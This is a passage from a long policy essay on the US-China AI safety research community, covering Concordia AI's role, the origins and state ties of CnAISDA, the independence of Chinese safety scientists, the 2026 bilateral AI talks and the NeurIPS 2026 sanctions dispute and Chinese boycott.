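The other risk exists even while Mei stays. If Mei reads ten Chinese papers and recommends the best three, the four Londoners will overrate Chinese research, and they won't correct the mistake by talking to each other because they all heard from Mei. Similarly, EconoTimes repeated Concordia's latest monthly count of Chinese safety papers, and a reader who found the number in both places would still have only one source for it.

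The senior scientists in the real network would hardly notice if Concordia closed. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee on which Tse sat with Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou, who can all contact each other directly. The Safe AI Forum runs the IDAIS meetings, and Brookings and Tsinghua run their own dialogue.

Other organisations also convene experts. CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes a March meeting that a Fudan University centre organised with the Safe AI Forum and a Tongji University centre, and does not name Concordia as an organiser. Even at the World AI Conference, Concordia was one of several hosts. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), records that the institute held its own forum for more than 300 people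 on 18 July. CnAISDA, the state-linked association, held a closed dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure the same day, according to I-AIIG.

Li argues that cooperation would survive the loss of any single channel because the people involved know each other and would find other routes. That is probably right for the people at these meetings. It is less convincing for a doctoral student in Chengdu who has never met Bengio, or for a Western researcher who wants to know which Chinese group works on deception, because both depend on Concordia's database and introductions. Other English-language sources, such as ChinAI and the *Forum* in which Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about the 2026 conference, mostly follow policy and official tests rather than every technical paper. If Concordia closed, existing friendships would mostly survive, but new ones would be harder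 to form.

### Does Concordia make Chinese safety work look stronger than it is?

Concordia has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work is substantial. Its purpose is to encourage such work, its partners do some of it, and Western readers would need an intermediary less if there were little to report. The title of Tse's article in Time supports one side of an American argument.

Yet Concordia AI often publishes unflattering facts about AI safety in China. When it reported CAICT's low ranking of loss of control, it added that CAICT had found most coding models poorly protected against misuse by hackers. Concordia called the companies' accounts of how they kept their safety commitments "relatively generic". It also counted 16 safety forums at the World AI Conference in 2025, barely more than the 15 in 2024. Its own index rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as lower-risk than several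 Chinese ones, which suggests that it isn't trying to flatter China.

A newsletter about AI safety in China can be accurate and still mislead, because it features people who work on safety and readers may forget how many AI developers do not. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from two American analysts who attended the conference. Alvin Graylin found that China's leading AI companies generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and that loss of control was "largely absent" from their priorities. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of institutions, in which Shanghai builds the tests and Beijing works out which risks to test for. The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing laboratories and institutes that study safety. Concordia's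 picture matches Triolo's, so it seems reliable on the researchers but could leave a careless reader too optimistic about the companies.

Readers can also check what Concordia says about companies and the government against other sources, including AI Frontiers' finding on the Seoul commitments. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Outside critics have interests too. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, begins with how Chinese AI threatens American national security before it assesses the risks of Chinese systems.

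The paper counts are harder to check because there seems to be no independent recount, though doing one would not be difficult. A researcher could take the safety papers from a few major conferences, pick out those with authors at Chinese institutions, and see how many are in Concordia's database. The researcher could also check whether the database includes papers that others would not call safety research.

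### Subjects that are hard to raise in Beijing

Concordia cannot write freely about everything, because it is based in Beijing and needs permission to hold events and officials who will talk to it. The obvious test is whether it can write freely about political censorship, which is central to the official meaning of *anquan*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's goals create "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists", which presumably apply to Concordia as well.

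None of the 12 posts that Concordia's newsletter published between late May and the end of October 2026 mentions censorship in its headline or summary. The posts cover loss of control, cyberattacks, open-weight models, export controls and the talks between China and the United States. The monitoring platform has no category for political content either. Headlines are only a rough guide to a newsletter's contents, however. Western frameworks for frontier risk also leave out censorship, and someone who worries about AI-assisted bioweapons might ignore it wherever they lived. The evidence therefore can't show whether Concordia is avoiding the subject or just has a narrow focus.

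The omission doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know whether Fudan's experiments on self-replication are sound, but it could badly mislead one who wants to know what a Chinese company is promising when it promises *anquan* testing, because much of that testing may concern the model's output about Taiwan. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) and the work of the China Media Project cover that side of the subject in English.

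## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the Chinese state

Several of the Chinese scientists who sign joint statements with Western colleagues also represent China abroad through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen. It is not obvious that the same people can belong to an epistemic community, whose members share beliefs about a problem, and also serve their country's interests, as its representatives are supposed to.

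### How CnAISDA came about

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, reconstruct its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. By their account, a small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at a summit that China also attended, and some of China's best-connected experts began to want one of their own. Several said so in June 2024, on a panel at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) conference. The next month Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*

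That July the Communist Party's leaders also set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Many observers expected an agency that would test models. Instead, rival groups set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a network with a different name. There was no official announcement until the association launched months later at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

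If the government had planned the association from the start, it would probably not have allowed so much confusion. Singer and colleagues believe that experts persuaded the state, which is more likely than the state having recruited them. Concern about risk may not have been the experts' only motive, since the winner could expect prestige and invitations abroad.

In the end nobody won outright. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, which I-AIIG lists as its founders:

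- Universities: Tsinghua and Peking University.
- Research institutes: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: CAICT, which tests models, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Unlike the association's other members, CCID mostly promotes industry. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and offers testing services to the arms industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that it may be there to argue for development against the members who care most about safety. The association's name also reflects both priorities, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

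Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and the arrangement spared the Chinese government from choosing between rivals. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more critical. It calls CnAISDA a "loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and suggests that the government had not yet decided what it wanted.

### What it does, and what it lacks

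The British institute has an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. Like its American counterpart, it tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and does its own research. In June 2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Its website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for foreign readers. AI Frontiers described the same shortages that October.

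Some of CnAISDA's members test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for the evaluations it published in July 2025. But these members tested models before CnAISDA existed and do not need its permission to continue.

Most of the association's known activity consists of meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it held panels on subjects such as verifying claims about AI systems, and it reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments under its own name. On 18 July 2026, it held a closed evening meeting for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG reports that Yao described Tsinghua's progress in automating safety tests and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and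 "cognitive erosion". A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a way to grade the maturity of an organisation's safety work. The subjects were more technical than in Paris, but the work was still done by the association's members rather than the association itself.

These meetings give China a substitute for membership in the international network of national institutes. China was left out when the network first formed, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. American policy has also made contact harder. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars trade with the organisations it names. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage conversation as well, although the list does not forbid it.

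The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris kept much of the scientists' thinking, even though CnAISDA is a semi-official body. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and for countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. Both ideas resemble requests in the IDAIS statements of 2024, which Yao and Xue had signed. The document also follows the usual positions of Chinese diplomats by making the United Nations the central place for consultation and calling on leading countries to help developing ones. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese text proposes only early warning. This difference matters because setting a threshold requires someone to decide in advance how much danger is unacceptable.

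CnAISDA's legal position is still unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its main public voice, said that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning agency, confirmed this. Neither said who can give it orders. But by July 2026, I-AIIG was describing the association as "representing China". What people say on its behalf is therefore weak evidence of what they think, and what they say elsewhere is better.

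### Advisers who warn of catastrophe

Three of its leaders have warned of extreme risks in their own names while holding positions close to the state. The details come from Singer and colleagues:

| | Ties to the state | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body to the science ministry | Co-wrote the 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" |
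| Andrew Yao | Received a public letter of praise from President Xi; heads Tsinghua's College of AI | Told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" |
| Zeng Yi | Sits on the national committee for AI governance; directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute | Warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction |

Xue and Zeng have worked on bodies that shape policy, whereas Yao's influence seems to depend more on prestige. A researcher might want such a post for the chance to influence policy. In 2021, the advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI, including that it remain under human control at all times, two years before any of these scientists signed a joint warning with Western colleagues.

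Haas expected successful communities to gain posts in national governments and international organisations, because an idea lasts longer when the people who hold it run the office that applies it. He distinguished such people from ordinary bureaucrats by whether belief or the agency's interest explains their actions, and Zeng does fairly well on this test. Anyone who runs an AI safety institute has an interest in saying that AI is dangerous, but Zeng signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, before the Beijing institute existed.

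### The independence objection

Critics of the idea that Chinese scientists belong to a transnational community can make a more general argument:

1. Members of an epistemic community must hold their beliefs for their own reasons.
2. The Chinese state can reward or punish researchers for what they say.
3. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a Chinese researcher's beliefs from the state's instructions.

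If all three claims are true, nobody has good grounds for counting these researchers as members.

The first claim is roughly right, but it is too strict if it means that the state must have had no part in forming the belief. Many people take up a subject because someone offers to fund it and then come to care about it. The American government chose many of the arms control experts in Adler's study, and they still developed their own ideas. Haas's theory requires that members would change their minds in response to evidence, but not simply because an official told them to.

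Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, who keep research priorities in line with national ones. The state also funds laboratories, appoints advisers and decides who represents China abroad. It can punish researchers for what they say, but this influences them only on subjects where the state has a preference. In 2023, when Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin warned of extinction from AI, the government's main worry about chatbots was politically sensitive content. It had little reason to order such a warning, and it does not seem to have punished them for it, since it later nominated Zeng to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel.

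Western researchers depend on powerful institutions too. Many who contribute to the joint reports work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which pay their salaries and control the models they study. Others work for governments. The first director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned shortly after President Trump took office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Excluding everyone who depends on such institutions would remove many of the community's Western members along with the Chinese ones.

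Chinese researchers face greater pressure than American ones, and it comes from a single source, the party-state, which is hard to escape. A researcher who falls out with a company in San Francisco can join a university or a charity and criticise the company from there. An American safety researcher can also call the president's AI policy reckless without ending their career. In China, the Party oversees the universities, the state funds the leading public laboratories, and independent researchers have almost no funding.

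The third claim does not follow from the second, because some statements are much more informative than others. Suppose an observer thinks a scientist is equally likely to be a sincere believer or to be following instructions. The scientist signs a text that the government likes. If both types would sign it with a probability of 80 per cent, the observer should still put the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent. Now suppose the scientist signs a text that would hurt Chinese companies. If 40 per cent of believers would sign it but only 10 per cent of those following instructions would, the chance of sincerity rises to 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an observer can learn something even about people under pressure from statements that an instructed person would be unlikely to make.

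### When scientists went beyond the official position

One such statement is Yao's remark about elimination, made in July 2024 at a Shanghai conference that the government helps to run. The official explanation of the Party's new goal for AI supervision that month mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not go nearly as far. Officials have since moved closer to Yao's view, although the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers still largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

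Open-weight models, a Chinese strength, offer a better test. In February 2025, in the article that introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers, Fu Ying defended open-source AI and challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about it. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio in signing the London statement, which called for delaying the most dangerous open-weight releases. If Fu and Yao were both following instructions, the instructions must have changed in between. This is possible, since by July 2026 the government was reportedly considering controls on exporting advanced models, and Yao may have known in April that its position was shifting. But a simpler explanation is that two people in the same circle disagreed, or that Yao was more impressed by the new evidence on cyberattacks.

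None of these statements challenged the Party's authority. A Chinese scientist who thought the government was recklessly putting growth ahead of safety might say so in private at home, and foreigners would never hear of it. The evidence therefore supports these scientists' sincerity much better than it supports the idea that they say everything they think. Sincerity matters more for membership, since Haas did not require members to criticise their governments, but what they leave unsaid could matter a great deal to anyone relying on Chinese experts to raise the alarm about a Chinese model.

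Chinese scientists would face a harder test if their government lost interest in extreme risks and they had to choose between working on those risks and keeping their access to officials. The leading Chinese researchers have not had to make that choice. American researchers faced something similar in 2025, when Trump's officials stopped using the language of safety, and many of the researchers continued their work.

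### Did rivalry sideline the experts?

Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William & Mary, applies the theory of epistemic communities to AI safety in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish argues that the AI safety movement had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but had failed to gain lasting influence in either country. In the United States, early openness to regulation under President Biden gave way to political division and pressure to deregulate. In China, the state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a role in its institutions, but its policies put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that governments can push even a strong community aside when its aims conflict with their pursuit of power.

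Kalish studies a coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates, which is wider than Haas's definition allows, because some advocates would presumably keep campaigning whatever the evidence showed. The period Kalish covers also ends before CnAISDA began. Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus covers a later period and separates government coordination from joint research, which Kalish's argument can seem to join. Li accepts that the governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement, but finds that joint research continued and even grew. Rivalry had reduced the experts' influence without breaking up the network.

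Some evidence suggests that the experts' ideas reached Chinese leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues think that the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced this language, but that the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice in international discussions. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology.

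Other officials could have produced similar policies for reasons of their own. That same month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but a security minister could want more control over a powerful technology without any influence from Yao or Bengio. The scientists' influence is easier to trace in a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank that writes for Chinese policymakers. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report, which Chinese and Western scientists had produced together, to argue that AI was advancing fast. It also warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

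American policy on AI safety went back and forth. After Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was renamed but kept many of its main functions. By the spring of 2026, Trump's officials wanted to discuss the dangers of AI with China.

### The government talks of 2026

The United States and China had tried to discuss AI before. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former member of the Biden administration says American officials pushed to put AI on the leaders' agenda and at first got "a cold shoulder" because China resented American export controls. China later agreed, partly because other countries expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership. The former official credits diplomats rather than scientists with the agreement.

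When the delegations finally met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the meeting achieved little. By contrast, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits it with leading to an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Both accounts can be right, since the agreement covered one narrow subject and formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years.

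Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the dialogue on 19 May (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Washington did not issue a matching statement, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* took this as a sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin within four to eight weeks.

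Chinese and American officials held the first session of their AI talks in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement still used the old term. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

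On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, a plan that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also describes. The presidents met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the countries' disputes over chips and export controls remained open. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed on the principle that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*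 (2026)). It is unclear whether the negotiators held the separate round planned for November.

Some Americans doubt that any of this will achieve much. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with as much pressure on chips as possible. McGuire is criticizing the Chinese government, though, and Yao could be sincere about the dangers of AI even if the government's negotiators are not.

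### What the governments took from unofficial meetings

Chinese experts published their own proposals for the talks just before and during Trump's visit to Beijing. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work at Tsinghua CISS, which runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Fudan centre that organised a workshop with the Safe AI Forum in March. The table sets their proposals, as AI Safety in China summarises them, beside what the governments had announced by late November:

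| Proposal in May 2026 | Made by | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | Xiao, Cai | Agreed in September |
| Exchanges on how to test models | Xiao, Cai | Expected by Bessent as part of the dialogue |
| Discussion of terms and risk frameworks | Xiao | Only the White House's report of an agreed name |
| Joint or parallel exercises based on imagined crises | Xiao | None |
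| Extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia | Sun | None, though Bessent reported a broader principle on military AI |
| A role for the Global South | Cai | None; the talks remain between two countries |

The first two matches are close, but they do not prove that the governments took the ideas from these experts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, so officials hardly needed an expert to suggest a way of warning each other. Well-connected experts may also propose what they have heard their government is about to accept.

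The incident channel is the most likely to have an unofficial origin, because experts had worked on it well before the summit. Concordia's July 2025 workshop was about incident warnings, and they were among the London signatories' requests in April 2026. Bessent also wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which had been the London statement's main concern only a month earlier. But the scientists and officials may simply have reacted to the same new models. Memoirs, draft agreements or interviews with the negotiators could settle the question, as they did for Adler's history of arms control, but such evidence usually takes years to appear.

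Tsinghua CISS presented its 2026 report on AI in China and the United States as a contribution to the new government talks. In October, Brookings hosted a discussion of practical next steps, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Whether such advice shapes the results of the talks will depend partly on who implements them. As late as 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staff from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its American counterparts could at least agree on what a test result means, while trade negotiators would have to ask them.

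## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026

Governments can disrupt contact between researchers without meaning to, because conferences have to obey sanctions law. On 23 March 2026, the foundation that runs NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, published a handbook for its December meeting. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that, according to The Wire China, named dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The ban seemed to cover their researchers' co-authors too, so an American professor who had written a paper with a Megvii engineer might have had to submit it elsewhere.

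### From rule to apology

Two days later the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule promptly, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members.

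The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a state-affiliated federation of scientific societies, followed on 27 March, announcing in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend the conference and would give NeurIPS papers less weight in grant applications. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* quotes CAST as accusing the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life.

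Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to restrict anyone beyond what the law required.

The organisers had reasons to correct the rule besides the boycott, although the timing makes the boycott look like the cause. They said the rule was a mistake, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes confusion and anger among researchers generally. The boycott probably sped up the correction, because NeurIPS would have struggled to run without Chinese authors and reviewers. Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor of papers in 2025.

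### Two kinds of sanctions list

NeurIPS has to follow the US Treasury Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), many of them terrorist groups and drug traffickers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It allows papers from institutions that the government classes as "Non-SDN".

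Huawei is one of these. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* labels its parent company "Non-SDN" because the company is on a separate list of Chinese firms that Washington links to the military. The notice in the Federal Register (2021) forbids Americans to buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on that list, or investments based on them. It does not forbid Americans to review those companies' papers. OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* also lets American-run stock exchanges continue to handle trades in these securities. According to the WIRED article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, Washington limits business with the organisations in the broader database but has no rules about their academic publishing.

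The lists are easy to confuse. NeurIPS's corrected rule wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, and the machine-written summary beside Caixin Global's article wrongly puts Huawei on the SDN list. UNC Charlotte's *Prohibited Entity Lists* names both of OFAC's lists together. A professor who treats every name on such a page as off limits will give up contacts that the law allows. NeurIPS did roughly the same for four days.

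### Measures that outlasted the apology

The Chinese measures did not all end when NeurIPS corrected its rule:

| Body | Measure in March 2026 | Limits | What is known of it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Call to refuse reviewing and submit no papers | None | No public withdrawal is known |
| CCF | Threat to drop NeurIPS from its recommended list | Only if NeurIPS did not correct the rule promptly | Apparently not carried out |
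| CAST | No funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 | Scholars can apply for other conferences | No public reversal is known |
| CAST | NeurIPS 2026 papers no longer count as representative work in applications for CAST projects | CAST still recognises a paper's influence if a Chinese national society evaluates it | Still in force in April |

The evidence on CCF's list is limited. myhuiban's *NeurIPS 2026*, an unofficial index, still listed the conference with CCF's top grade, A, in late May. Chinese universities use CCF's ratings in promotions and performance reviews, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. CCF's threat was therefore more serious than CAST's measures, which apply only to CAST's own money.

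Even a lower grade may deter fewer people than CCF would like. CCF had recently cut another AI conference, IJCAI, from A to B, yet Leiphone reports that researchers in China sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60 per cent of the total. Leiphone concludes that people overrate the influence of CCF's grades. But many of those researchers had probably begun their papers before they heard about the downgrade, so the next IJCAI will be a better test of its effect.

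### Chinese participation in December

NeurIPS 2026 opened in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller venues in Paris and Atlanta starting three days later. No breakdown of submissions, reviewers or attendance by country seems to have appeared by then, so nobody outside the organisation can say how much Chinese participation changed. A boycott would have to be large to affect the whole conference, which in 2025 received 21,575 submissions, accepted 5,290, and used 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs, who oversee the reviewers.

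A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China in April that many peers had decided not to submit papers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because co-authors in other regions and companies faced different pressures.

Other Chinese researchers took part. NetEase's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) reports that a paper from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the University of Southern California was a runner-up for best paper. The paper proves that a model that compresses its data imperfectly can still make reliable long-term predictions under certain conditions. The deadline was in May, so the researchers submitted it after the boycott call. Yisen Wang of Peking University helped organise the tutorials, and someone from Ant Group helped run the evaluations and datasets track.

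Liu Tieyan, the founding dean of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he would be the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give one at the main venue. Liu had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft. Invited speakers are prominent researchers, however, and ordinary submissions from China could have fallen by a third without changing who was invited.

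Chinese researchers remained strong at other conferences that year, but those results cannot be used to judge how researchers responded to the dispute. The conferences collect papers months in advance, so the authors had almost certainly submitted before 23 March. PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* reports that mainland China and Hong Kong supplied more than half the accepted papers at ICLR, and takes this as a sign that geopolitics had not deterred Chinese researchers. NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) places Tsinghua and Peking University in the lead at ICML in July.

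### Safety papers and workshops

The original rule's effect on safety research depends on which lists the database drew on. If the database covered only companies such as Huawei, the rule would not have affected most Chinese safety groups, because they work at universities. If it also included the Commerce Department's Entity List, the rule would have excluded BAAI, which co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting. CCF, by contrast, called on every computer scientist in China to boycott the conference. For safety researchers at Fudan or Peking University, the boycott was probably a bigger obstacle than the rule that provoked it.

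Safety was still on the programme, with Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind due to speak in Sydney on using reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) to make AI agents follow human values. The number of workshops, where researchers discuss unfinished work, rose from 63 in 2025 to 102 in 2026, chosen from 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). Part of that growth came from adding a third venue, and the totals do not separate safety from other subjects or show where the organisers work.

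After sorting the accepted papers by subject and country, a researcher could compare the change at NeurIPS with the change at a conference that nobody boycotted, such as ICML. To use invented numbers, if the Chinese share of safety papers fell from 40 to 30 per cent at NeurIPS but only from 40 to 38 per cent at ICML, the dispute might explain about eight percentage points of the fall. The same comparison for joint papers by Chinese and American authors would show whether such teams avoided NeurIPS more than others did.

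A count of papers would still not measure any damage to the informal contact that Haas emphasised. Co-authors usually know each other already, but a doctoral student might go to Sydney to meet someone who works on deception in AI models. If the student stays at home, no existing collaboration ends, so the loss does not appear in any database.

### Protest and pressure

Researchers and official bodies objected to the same rule in different ways. Caixin Global's summary names three researchers who turned down work for NeurIPS. Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng of Tencent declined senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, for the first time since 2020, declined to review. According to the WIRED article, the original rule would have affected Tencent, so Tu and Chang had their employer's interests to defend as well as a principle. Jiang's refusal is better evidence of conviction, because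 someone at an American university has little to gain from pleasing CAST or CCF.

The Chinese researchers who were still hesitating in April had a reason other than protest, since the organisers had already withdrawn the rule. The former area chair told The Wire China that colleagues feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" at home and harm their careers. CAST's decision to keep its measures after the apology could only strengthen that fear.

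The researchers who ran the conference had little control either. In its apology, NeurIPS said the organising committee was "particularly saddened to learn" of the mistake, which suggests that the foundation had published the rule without the committee understanding what it would do. The foundation, which answers to American law, and CAST, which answers to the Chinese state, could both change the terms on which scientists met before many of those scientists had expressed an opinion.

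Some Chinese researchers concluded that they should depend less on foreign institutions. Lijun Wu, a member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". According to The Wire China, CAST and other national bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. A researcher could agree with Wu and still share all of an American colleague's causal beliefs about loss of control, but the two would have fewer chances to discover this if each attended only domestic conferences.

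### Visas, travel and American law

Visa problems kept some Chinese researchers from attending IJCAI, which met in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026. China had the most registered participants, with 669, two more than Germany, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said that strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. The organisers were considering changes to the programme to help more Chinese researchers take part in 2027, when the conference moves to Kyoto.

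Scientists told The Wire China that American visa restrictions cause similar trouble. Chinese researchers could at least attend the main NeurIPS meeting in Sydney without an American visa, though they still needed an Australian one.

ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026) says that in March 2026 Beijing had also reportedly stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus, which Meta wanted to buy, from leaving China. This is weak evidence of a general limit on researchers, because the case concerned a valuable company rather than academic travel.

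Some American politicians want to restrict joint research itself. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. That September the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a clause that would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with any of a wide range of Chinese institutions. The clause would have affected university laboratories, where much of the joint safety work takes place, but Congress left it out of the final law.

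Researchers can also restrict themselves more than the law requires. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Although the professor's research is public, they are very careful about dealings with Chinese colleagues and now find it hard to recruit students from Tsinghua or Peking University.

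### Are the two communities separating?

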